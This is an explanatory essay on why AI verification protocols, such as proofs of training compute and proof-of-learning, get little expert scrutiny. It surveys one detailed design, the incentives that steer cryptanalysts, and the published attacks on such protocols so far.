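# Expert scrutiny of AI verification protocols: how scarce it is and what could increase it

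## What an AI verification protocol is and where it can fail

An AI verification protocol is a fixed procedure that one party uses to convince another that a claim about the training or use of an AI system is true. The claim may be that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, that it kept some class of data out of the training set, or that a data centre ran only approved models. Regulators mostly take such claims on trust. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if training it took more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the company that trained the model reports how many it used.

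Much of the interest in these protocols comes from people who think about agreements between rival states. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They expect states to demand the same of an AI agreement if a hidden violation could threaten a state's security.

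A protocol deserves that kind of reliance only if capable people have tried to break it and failed. Cryptographers call the search for attacks on a design cryptanalysis, which is different from looking for errors in a program that implements the design. The amount and kind of cryptanalysis a protocol needs depend on how it works.

### Basic terms

The prover makes a claim and may cheat, and the verifier checks the claim. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, assumes the hardest case, in which both are states with the best hacking capabilities in the world. In this case, the prover owns the computers and wants to break the rules in secret. The prover can't hand everything over for checking, because the verifier may want to use the inspection to steal model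 weights, code or data.

Soundness means that a cheating prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim only with negligible probability, i.e. one too small to exploit in practice.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. The prover runs the data through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. If the hash function is good, nobody can find a second input with the same fingerprint, so the prover cannot swap the data later. Large data is usually committed with a Merkle tree. The prover hashes small pieces of the data, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The prover can later open one entry by showing it with the few hashes that connect it to the root.

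A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows some secret data, called the witness, that satisfies a public condition, and reveals nothing else about the data. In AI, the witness might be a model's weights, and the condition might be that the committed model produces a certain answer to a certain prompt.

Hash functions and digital signature schemes are examples of primitives, the basic building blocks from which cryptographers assemble everything else.

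### The main families

In one approach, the prover saves checkpoints of the model during training, and the verifier reruns the training between two of them to see whether the second follows from the first. This takes little compute, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the assurance is statistical rather than cryptographic, and that researchers have published attacks on early versions.

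Zero-knowledge proofs of inference or training give cryptographic assurance, but they are slow to generate. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes, and that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Recomputing a sample of the work takes less computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all traffic into and out of a data centre. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, so that the work can be rerun in a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a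 96% chance of catching at least one, whatever the size of the data centre.

Hardware attestation requires verifiers to trust the chip, which runs only approved system software and signs certificates stating which code and data produced a result. Several manufacturers already sell versions of the necessary features, but in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that attackers could hack the current ones.

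### One proposal, step by step

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) combines several of these ideas into a design for verifying the initial training of the largest models.

Before training, the prover writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step. It covers the model's architecture, the numerical precision, how the work is divided among machines and the order of the data. The prover then publishes one hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification stays secret, which is unusual. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) states that proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, because the public proof or the checking algorithm encodes it.

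At this point the hash only records what the prover intends to do. To link the hash to real machines, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The prover publishes these hashes in a chain where each link depends on the one before, so nobody can reorder or replace them afterwards.

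All of this evidence comes from the prover, who could in principle invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened. The design therefore adds an outside check, using devices on the cables between machines to hash the passing traffic. The verifier owns these devices in the stronger version, while the weaker version uses programmable network cards with signed software. Neither version covers the traffic among GPUs inside a single machine.

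The verifier then challenges the prover, using a random seed it committed to before training started. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the prover must account for. The verifier reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain, because a prover who knew the seed earlier could cheat on everything it didn't select. To respond, the prover reloads the stored weights, reruns the selected steps and recovers the actual numbers.

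Last, the prover feeds those numbers into a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. The program here is a public checker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate it with a two-layer network spread over two machines. Suppose the verifier's seed selects one output of the first layer. The checker:

1. confirms that the relevant inputs and weights match the published hashes;
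2. multiplies them out and confirms that the result matches another published hash;
3. applies the activation function and checks that result against its own hash;
4. confirms that the same number appears at the right place in the message that the network device hashed on its way to the second machine.

The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights, the data or the intermediate numbers. Each proof can also include a running total of arithmetic operations, which the design would use to enforce a limit on computation.

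The paper measures one major source of overhead, making training exactly repeatable. GPUs normally add numbers in varying order, so rounding gives slightly different results each time, but a rerun must reproduce the original results to the last bit for the hashes to match. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and eight H100 GPUs, repeatability slowed training by 1.6% with short sequences and 8.2% with the longest tested. In benchmarks of communication between GPUs, the repeatable settings reduced bandwidth on large messages by 64% to 89% for one common way of splitting a model within a machine. According to the paper, a custom program could avoid most of that loss.

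The rest is estimated. For a 405-billion-parameter model and a $100 million budget, they expect a total overhead of 2% to 10%, about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one full training step, and about $326,000 for a realistic mix of challenges. The proving estimates assume about 90 algebraic constraints for each multiply-and-add, a guess that they say could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and a proving speed that they admit may be optimistic. They allow about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept. Nobody had yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that computes how to change the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. They call this their highest-risk milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The claim of "possible" in their title therefore rests on the estimated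 costs of parts, several of which nobody has built.

### Four layers where a flaw can sit

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues bound the chance that the verifier accepts a false record by adding up the probabilities of the ways it could happen. The prover might open a commitment to different data, the sampling might miss the corrupted steps or the corrupted numbers within a step, a false proof might pass, or the seed might not stay secret. At their working point, with 1% of steps corrupted and 1,000 steps sampled, the largest term is the chance that the sample misses every corrupted step, which is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. They describe this as "detection-grade" assurance. It is much weaker against a prover who corrupts very few steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, a single corrupted step would escape the same sample 99 times out of 100.

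The terms of that sum belong to different layers of the design, and the layers would need different people to examine them.

The lowest layer is the cryptographic primitive, here the hash function. If someone learned to construct two datasets with the same hash, the prover could commit to one and later present the other, and the layers above could not prevent it. The network devices use SHA-256, which much of the internet depends on, while the proof uses a newer hash function that takes less computation to prove. Almost all of this layer is also used outside AI verification.

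The proof system is the next layer up. A flaw in it would let the prover produce a valid-looking proof of a false statement even if every hash remained secure. The design uses an existing virtual machine (RISC Zero in the reference version), a kind of software that blockchain developers also use. But it adds eight special-purpose circuits, six of which encode floating-point operations and their rounding rules. One of them, for multiply-and-add, accounts for over 99% of the proving work. If that circuit left out a single necessary constraint, wrong products could pass as correct. Each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built version, and it is hard to see who outside AI verification would want them.

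The third layer is the protocol that joins the pieces. It specifies who commits to what, in which order, and what happens when something is missing. The protocol can fail even if each piece is sound. For example, if the verifier drew another step whenever the prover could not produce the data for the selected one, the prover could claim to have lost inconvenient records until the sample looked clean. The paper therefore requires the verifier to reject the run outright. It leaves other questions open, including what happens if the prover colludes with whoever controls the network device. Committing first and revealing later is an old pattern in cryptography, but no one else uses this particular arrangement of it.

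The top layer is the statement about machine learning that the proof establishes. In the June 2026 design, that statement is only that training conformed to a declared procedure. Xia and colleagues point out that a valid proof certifies whatever relation the designers encoded, which covers the task the user cares about only if it ties together the right model, input and computation. Any difference between what a protocol proves and what its users need to know is a specification gap. For example, the committed dataset might contain forbidden material disguised so that an agreed filter misses it, or the prover might run a second, undeclared training run in another building. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a cap on operations, may fail to prevent the dangerous capabilities that motivated it.

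The sum of error terms does not include these gaps, because it measures only departures from the declared procedure and takes the procedure as given. Finding them requires knowledge of both machine learning and cryptography, and no other industry will find them by accident. The specification is also secret, and although the checker limits the harm by rejecting any operation outside a public vocabulary, an outsider still cannot read what the prover declared within that vocabulary.

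The layers also depend on one another. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof of fine-tuning that is sound only if the commitments are binding and the underlying proof system is sound, and even then only within tolerances for rounding and approximation. A break in either of these lower layers would void the guarantee. Whether a cheater could achieve anything useful within the tolerances is a separate question about machine learning.

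### Why a secret flaw is worse than a published one

If only the prover knows about a flaw in the protocol, the verifier keeps accepting false claims, and with more confidence than if there were no protocol. Once someone publishes the flaw, the verifier can repair it, demand new evidence or stop relying on the protocol.

A secret flaw also defeats the argument for sampling. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell: a party that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss it would suffer if exposed exceeds the expected gain. The sampling formula gives the correct chance of detection only if each check recognises a false record. If the prover can forge a passing answer, 3,200 checks detect no more than one would, and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. The prover needs only one exploit that open testing has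 missed, and Cankaya adds that it can build a replica of the verification system, rehearse attacks on it in private, and use only those that work reliably.

Two safeguards can limit the damage. Baker and colleagues would combine technical checks with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which do not share the same flaw. And if the prover must keep old records, finding the flaw later may expose past cheating, unless the flaw also lets the prover forge them. Both safeguards help more the sooner an outsider finds the flaw.

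### What makes a protocol niche

How soon that happens depends partly on how niche the protocol is. A protocol, or one layer of it, is more niche when it has fewer users, less money at stake, less academic prestige for whoever breaks it, and a less stable specification.

The June 2026 design is niche on all four counts. It has no users yet. A forged training proof could have grave political consequences, but it would not let an attacker steal money, as a forged proof on a blockchain can. Breaking SHA-256 would make a cryptographer famous, while breaking a protocol that nobody has implemented would impress far fewer people. The design is also not yet stable. The paper lists thirteen open problems and leaves undecided which of three methods to use for matching the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model, so an attack on today's version might target a part that the next version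 drops.

The rest of the field looks similar. Cankaya presents the architecture as a working draft, asks readers to find its mistakes, and describes the field as short of both people and a shared vision. Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies they survey still need to be built or stress-tested, and they call for red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf, to test the proposals as they mature.

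## How cryptanalysts choose what to attack

Academic cryptanalysts mostly pick their own targets, so a protocol gets scrutiny only if some of them think it is worth their time. Heninger (2024) argued in the talk *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis* that there is little market for attacks on cryptography, but that market incentives still influence which work gets done. The talk draws on informal interviews with other researchers.

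### What an attack earns and what it costs

Cryptanalysts are usually rewarded with a paper, which does more for their reputation the more other people care about the target. Money matters less. Heninger thinks that whoever breaks cryptography in practice is probably either a government or someone pirating copy-protected content, which leaves few buyers for attacks. Some companies do employ cryptanalysts, including two that sell post-quantum cryptography (designed to resist quantum computers), because having them on staff establishes expertise. In a competition, cryptanalysts can also improve their own entry's chances by breaking a rival's.

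Publishing an attack can protect people who use the broken system, if no one has exploited the flaw yet. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein doubts that the field rewards protecting users. Bernstein (2020) complained that "avoiding errors would make papers too hard to write", and that protecting users would also make them too hard to write.

Cryptanalysts who attack a design mainly risk losing time. They have to learn the design and build tools to test ideas on it, and may find nothing. addxorrol's *Publication Economics and Cryptography Research* (2006), a blog post by someone who wanted to break ciphers for a living, explains why few young academics do. A researcher without tenure can propose a new protocol quickly, while trying to break an important algorithm could easily mean ten years with few publications. Heninger similarly advised students 18 years later that focusing on constructions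 is probably best for employment.

The risk is smaller where partial results count. AES, the standard data encryption cipher, scrambles its input in 10 to 14 repeated rounds, so analysts can attack a version with fewer rounds and publish how far they got. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed one such result in July 2026 on the blog Cryptography Engineering. The AI company Anthropic had used a model to improve an attack on seven-round AES by a modest constant factor over work from 2013. The attack still needs 2^89 cipher operations and 2^105 chosen messages, far more than is practical, but Green counts it as real progress. Factoring, the problem behind the RSA cryptosystem, has no such intermediate targets. According to Heninger, researchers get nothing for a failed attempt to factor faster, while in lattice cryptography a negative result can be a contribution.

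### A rough comparison

The value V of a year spent attacking a design can be written as

V = pB + qb − c

where p is the chance of a full break, B is what a full break is worth to the researcher, q and b are the chance and worth of a partial result, and c is the cost of learning the design and building tools. Let the unit be one ordinary paper that proposes a new design, and suppose that a year of design work reliably produces one. The numbers below are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

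| | AES | An AI verification protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full break (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Worth of a full break (B) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of a partial result (q) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Worth of a partial result (b) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of learning and tools (c) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of the year (V) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, attacking AES is nearly as good a use of a year as designing something new, almost entirely because of the partial results. The verification protocol is 5,000 times more likely than AES to be broken, yet attacking it is a poor career move because few people would notice the break and nobody has published a weakened version on which to measure progress. Attacking it also takes more work, because tools for AES already exist and the cipher has not changed since it became a standard in 2001, whereas verification protocols are still changing.

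Raising the reward for a full break increases the value of working on the protocol more than the value of working on AES. If B tripled, a year on the protocol would be worth 1.1, while a year on AES would rise only from 0.9 to 1.1. But this holds only while the protocol is easy to break. Once its designers have fixed the obvious flaws and p has fallen to 1 in 20, a year on the protocol is worth −0.25 even with the tripled reward. Volunteers would therefore tend to leave when the remaining flaws are hardest to find.

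A working attack on a treaty's verification protocol could be worth far more to a government that wants to cheat than a paper is to an academic, and the government can pay cryptanalysts whether or not they find a flaw. Bernstein (2022) points out that intelligence agencies hire cryptanalysts away from public research, and that the US National Security Agency advertises itself as the country's largest employer of mathematicians. Paul Kocher, one of Heninger's interviewees, said that in the classified world attackers get most of the budget and the glory. So a well-funded team may be privately looking for flaws in a protocol that public researchers ignore.

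### How many cryptanalysts there are

There seem to be no good figures for the number of cryptanalysts, the share of papers that attack schemes rather than design them, or the number of papers per scheme. The available figures cover cryptography as a whole. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the field's main preprint archive, which has 1,498 papers from 2019 (IACR, *All papers in 2019*) and 2,100 from 2024 (IACR, *All papers in 2024*), a rise of 40%. Some time before Crypto 2025, one of the association's flagship conferences, 363 people had registered, 167 of them students, which was lower than expected (IACR, 2025). Membership numbers would not help much, because anyone who attends an IACR conference becomes a member automatically unless they opt out (IACR, 2025).

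There are only guesses at how many experts a single specialty has. Virus Bulletin's *Backdoored standards show we desperately need more cryptographers* (2013) put the number of proper experts in elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the most widely used kinds, at "a few thousand, perhaps even fewer".

People in the field think that attack work has declined relative to design. Emmanuel Thomé, who works on factoring in France, told Heninger that there were a lot more cryptanalysis papers 25 or 30 years earlier. Heninger concluded that researchers were inventing new lattice assumptions (mathematical problems that must be hard for a design to be secure) faster than anyone could analyse them. Conference reviewers also have more to read. Abdalla (2025), speaking as the association's president, told members that the board was planning for a growing number of submissions.

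Cryptanalysts do attack obscure designs when the attack is easy enough. For example, Agha Aghayev and Nour-eddine Rahmani forged unlimited signatures in a little-known scheme that its designers had called post-quantum, in a paper announced in October 2025 (IACR, 2025). But when no one has published an attack on such a scheme, or on a neglected competition entry, it is hard to tell whether people tried and failed or never looked.

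### Yilei Chen's algorithm

Experts can gather quickly when a question is prestigious enough. On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. Finding the shortest vector between two of its points is easy in two dimensions but appears to be very hard in several hundred, even for a quantum computer. NIST, the US standards agency, had therefore chosen mostly lattice-based schemes to replace those that quantum computers are expected to break.

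Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed to estimate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5, where n is the number of dimensions, in time that grows only as a power of n. Earlier fast algorithms could guarantee only factors that grew almost exponentially with n. The result did not break NIST's schemes, because the algorithm needed a modulus (the number at which a scheme's arithmetic wraps around) of at least roughly n². Chen noted that the modulus of Kyber, NIST's main lattice encryption scheme, is closer to n. But Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, calculated that the attack should apply to BGV, a scheme for computing on encrypted data, and an improved version might have reached NIST's schemes too.

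Chen's paper was 63 pages long and its algorithm had nine steps. Schneier, in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, guessed that only a few cryptographers could understand all of it. Still, Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, recalls that cryptographers worldwide stopped other work to read it. Nigel Smart went through the parameters in public, got stuck on one condition on April 16, and had partly resolved it by the next day after writing to Chen. Aaronson (2024) reported in *That IACR preprint* that he had asked the leading experts for a verdict and none was ready to give one. In the comments on that post, Hans Heum announced a chat server to bring together specialists in lattices and quantum algorithms. It gained 400 members in two days, ten times as many as he expected.

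On April 18, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. The first eight steps prepare a quantum state, and the ninth was supposed to extract information from it, but this required the state's wave function to be periodic, and it was not. Chen confirmed the error the same day, wrote that he did not know how to fix it, and withdrew the main claim.

Much the same happened in August 2026, when Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired the quantum attack on RSA, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Solving that problem would also solve some lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes how Bernstein, Elena Kirshanova, Daniel Apon and others met on a chat server to check the draft, some with help from AI models. Nine days after Simon made the draft public, Gupte, Ragavan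 and Zhandry (2026) proved in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms* that the algorithm cannot work. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez (2026) finds in *Beyond LWE* that Simon's October 2026 reply does not remove the obstacle.

In both cases, looking took little effort because the experts already knew the underlying problems, and they had a strong reason to look because many of them had built their own work on lattices. They also had a specific argument to check, and either verdict would have been news. By contrast, someone who spends a week reading a new verification protocol and finds nothing wrong has little to publish. Even for Chen's algorithm, experts' attention may not have lasted. When Zhang proposed a repair in September 2025, the only published rebuttal that Fernandez mentions came a month later.

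### Too few analysts even for old problems

Wide use does not guarantee enough attention either. Along with the AES result, Anthropic published an attack on Hawk, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. Hawk's designers have since withdrawn it. Writing on Cryptography Engineering, Green was especially concerned that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, "even the older ones like RSA", for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

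This is one expert's impression, but it agrees with what others report. Schneier (2024) wrote in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* that lattice systems had not been analyzed nearly enough to justify confidence in them. Heninger's figures on factoring are more telling, because the security of RSA depends on factoring being hard. In data collected at Heninger's university, about 90% of the connections that used TLS 1.2, a common protocol for securing web traffic, relied on RSA signatures. Yet Heninger put funding for research on factoring with ordinary computers at no more than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, compared with roughly $1 billion for quantum computing. The standard factoring method has had the same asymptotic running time since the early 1990s. That could mean no better method exists, but it is weak evidence because so few people are looking for one.

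The McEliece encryption scheme dates from 1978 and had a reputation as a conservative choice. Fernandez traces a series of attacks on its structure that began only in 2024. By 2026, the estimated computation needed to recover a key with these attacks was low enough to put the scheme's security in question, although the estimates rest on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has advised against new deployments.

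If RSA and McEliece have had too few analysts, a protocol without users cannot expect many.

### The need for two kinds of expertise

AI verification protocols also take more effort to review, because a reviewer needs to understand both cryptography and how machine learning hardware handles numbers. Cryptographers mostly work with exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. AI chips round their results, so the order can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these discrepancies but does not eliminate them.

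A protocol can handle differences in rounding in two ways, and each needs an unusual reviewer. If it requires bit-for-bit agreement, as the June 2026 design for verifying training does, someone has to check that its circuits reproduce each GPU type's rounding in every case. If it allows small deviations, someone has to work out whether a cheater could push thousands of them in the same direction and end up with a meaningfully different model. Even an engineer who knows how rounding errors behave in normal training may never have had to think about someone choosing them.

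Heninger similarly considers factoring a poor topic for graduate students because it takes a deep background in both number theory and computer implementation. Chen's paper also called for expertise in two fields, lattices and quantum computing. Smart, an experienced cryptographer, warned readers that he was no expert in quantum algorithms, and Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024), said he was an expert in neither field.

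Heum's server shows that people can pool their knowledge instead of each learning both subjects. This worked because hundreds of participants already wanted to know the answer. For an obscure protocol, someone would first have to find a cryptographer and a GPU specialist willing to work on it, and the two would share the credit for a paper few people would read.

### Whether the fame of AI will attract reviewers

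The shortage might still ease on its own. AI is a much more exciting subject than attacking another round of AES, and showing that a country could secretly cheat on an AI treaty would make a researcher well known far beyond cryptography. Small fields can become fashionable. Heninger describes great enthusiasm and plenty of European funding for cryptography built on isogenies (maps between elliptic curves), partly because the problems appeal to number theorists and partly because NIST's competition drew attention to them.

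AI has already drawn some people into cryptanalysis. In 2019 A. Gohr used deep learning to improve attacks on a reduced version of Speck32, a small cipher. A survey listed in IACR's *All papers in 2024* counts 238 publications that had cited Gohr's paper by February 2025, and reviews 71 that worked on the same kind of attack. This is decent evidence that cryptographers like working with AI. But these papers use machine learning to attack ciphers, and the researchers who followed Gohr had a simple public target and a record to beat, which AI verification does not yet offer.

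Quantum computing is a less encouraging precedent. It is also famous, and far better funded than cryptanalysis, but Heninger observes that the people building the machines would mostly rather talk about simulating chemistry than breaking codes. Hardly any of the excitement has reached research on factoring with ordinary computers. AI's fame also gives potential reviewers better alternatives, since someone who understands rounding on GPUs can get a well-paid job making training faster.

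Even if the stakes attract researchers, they may come late, because breaking a verification protocol would bring the most fame once states depended on it. States would need the reviews before they sign an agreement, when a break would impress only a few specialists.

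## What has happened to AI verification protocols so far

Researchers have been designing AI verification protocols since about 2020, and at least four papers have since described attacks on them. The attacks targeted proofs that a prover trained a model and certificates that a model is accurate, fair or private. One flaw was found within five months, but others took years to find.

### Proof-of-learning

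The best-documented case is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (March 2021). It was meant for disputes over stolen models and for checking training that a company delegates to other people's computers. The prover logs the model's weights every k steps, along with the order of the data, its fingerprints and the training settings. A verifier then reruns the training between these saved checkpoints.

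Because reruns do not reproduce the logged weights exactly, the verifier accepts any result within a distance δ of them. It sets δ above the largest error that honest reruns produce, but well below the distance between two models trained separately. To save work, the verifier reruns only a few updates in each pass through the data. It picks the largest ones because Jia and colleagues expected forged logs to contain suspiciously large jumps.

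"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" claimed that forging a training log for a stolen model would take at least as much computation as training the model. It tested several ways of forging a log and found none that took less, but it did not prove the claim.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) at Zhejiang University forged logs with less work than training takes. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* showed that two assumptions had failed: that a result within δ of the log indicates honest training, and that someone with only the final weights and the dataset cannot easily find training data to fit an invented history. The attack did not exploit the hash functions or signatures.

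Some of the designers (Fang, Jia and colleagues) replied in May 2022 with a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They conceded that the protocol had vulnerabilities but disputed how Zhang's team had tested it. The team had reported rerun errors about ten times smaller than the designers could achieve across two machines, which suggested that it had forged and verified its logs on the same machine. It had also let the attacker choose k, which is the verifier's decision. When the designers reduced k from 100 to 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. They concluded that the problems were "easily addressed" if the prover published a hash of the training data instead of the data itself.

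The four people who wrote the post then helped write a paper that judged the protocol much more harshly. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) repeated the criticisms of Zhang's attacks but presented new ones that worked across different settings of the protocol and took a fraction of the computation. The new attacks did not need the training data, so hiding it behind a hash would not have stopped them.

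The paper also explains why the protocol is hard to repair. Nobody understands how rounding errors affect training well enough to set a tolerance that reliably separates noise from manipulation. And because the prover knows which updates the verifier will choose, it can steer the checks towards the parts of the log that will pass. (The exact reruns and late random challenges of the June 2026 design avoid both problems.) The protocol also assumes that knowing a model's final weights does not let someone construct a valid history for them with little computation. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack on this assumption, but showed that proving the assumption would require solving open problems in learning theory.

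### Later versions with narrower guarantees

Later designers made weaker claims for their protocols. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi and colleagues (2023) wanted the prover to show which data it had trained on, which is closer to what a regulator needs than proof of ownership. They stated explicitly that they had no provably correct protocol and offered a set of heuristic tests instead.

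In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave up on catching every cheat and tried instead to make cheating unprofitable. The prover must use random seeds assigned by the system, so the verifier can reproduce each stage of training much more closely. The verifier reruns a random selection of stages. They prove that a prover who cares only about payment can't gain by skipping work. That suits the intended use, a blockchain that pays people to train models. It is less reassuring against a government that might value a secret model more than any penalty. The proof also assumes that the prover and verifier do not collude.

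In August 2025, Chang, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had fixed the vulnerability in the original schemes, which rerun training. They also slightly changed a known attack to break a newer kind of scheme, which examines the statistics of the training history without looking at the data. No attack on that kind of scheme had been published before.

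To end this cycle, Chang and colleagues first defined what an attacker can and cannot do, then looked for a difference between honest and forged records that would hold for every attack within those limits. In the resulting scheme, the verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce the logged history, trains new models on that data and tests them on real data. Forged histories should yield poor data, and if several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose history yields the most accurate models. The scheme resisted the attacks that had broken its predecessors, but only its designers have published tests of it.

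Even a perfect scheme of this kind would not be enough for a treaty. In an ownership dispute, the cheater did not train the model and has to invent a training history, whereas a state that violates a treaty has trained the model itself and wants to hide or misdescribe the real history.

### Certificates that held only for the test data

Another group of protocols certifies how a finished model behaves. Suppose an insurer uses a secret model to decide claims, and an auditor wants to know whether it is accurate. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers. The insurer commits to its model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gets, say, at least 95% of the test cases right. Customers can later demand proof that the insurer used the same model to decide their claims.

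In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed that such a certificate can be worthless. A test score predicts performance on new cases only if nobody tailored the model to the test. But many of these schemes let the provider see the test data before committing to a model, or allow auditors to use public datasets. The provider can then prepare a model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere, without proving anything false to the auditor.

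In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. In others, the model treated men and women almost equally during the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. The experiments used six standard datasets, on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, and the audit usually contained 1,000 cases. Common statistical tests that compare the provider's training data with the auditor's data did not reliably reveal the manipulation. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

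Researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six, zkCNN (2021), ezDPS (2023) and a 2020 scheme for proving the accuracy of decision trees, were vulnerable only if the auditor used data that the provider already knew. Two others, Confidential-PROFITT (2022) and P2NIA (2025), which certify fairness, were vulnerable without that condition.

The sixth, Confidential-DPproof (2024), failed for a different reason. It certifies that a company trained its model with differential privacy, meaning with enough random noise that no single person's record has much influence on the result. The usual calculation of how much noise is enough assumes that each person contributes only one record, which the proof does not establish.

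Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is technically correct. The schemes have a specification gap because their proofs establish what the designers said they would, but not what auditors need to know.

The main repair is to change the order of the steps. The provider commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only then does the provider prove its score. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts the model if its error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ (here δ is a margin for chance). The probability of accepting a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is then at most

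2e^(−2nδ²)

plus a small allowance for breaking the cryptography. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07%. So an auditor who wants at most 5% errors would accept up to 7% in the test, and could be confident that the true rate was no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

With this repair, the audit normally reveals the test cases to the provider, so the auditor has to collect new ones each time, hide them with cryptography that needs more computation, or keep checking the model in use. The guarantee also covers only cases like those the auditor sampled, so it would not rule out a model that behaves differently in rare situations. The repair does not work for Confidential-DPproof, because there the provider chooses the training data and the auditor has nothing to sample. One possible fix is for each person to sign their own record,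 but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently and securely.

### The record so far

The table gives the time from each protocol's publication to the flaw. Where only the year of publication is known, the time is approximate.

| Protocol | What the prover claims | Time to published flaw | Found by | Assumption that failed | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (March 2021) | It trained the model | 5 months | Zhang and colleagues | A result within the tolerance indicates honest training | Machine learning |
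| Proof-of-learning (March 2021) | It trained the model | 1 to 2 years | Fang and colleagues | Checking the largest updates catches forgeries | Protocol |
| Statistics-based proof of training | It trained the model | Still recent when broken in 2025 | Chang and colleagues | Forged histories have recognisable statistics | Machine learning |
| Decision-tree proof (2020), zkCNN (2021), ezDPS (2023) | The model is accurate | About 6, 5 and 3 years | Luck and colleagues | The provider has not seen the test data | Protocol and machine learning |
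| Confidential-PROFITT (2022), P2NIA (April 2025) | The model is fair | About 4 years and 15 months | Luck and colleagues | The provider has not tailored the model to the audit | Protocol and machine learning |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Training protected privacy | About 2 years | Luck and colleagues | Each person contributes one record | Machine learning |

The first attack on proof-of-learning came quickly, which is evidence against the view that experts simply neglect AI verification protocols. But proof-of-learning was a more attractive target than most such protocols. Jia and colleagues published it at a leading security conference and made a bold claim without a proof, which anyone with a few GPUs and knowledge of machine learning could test.

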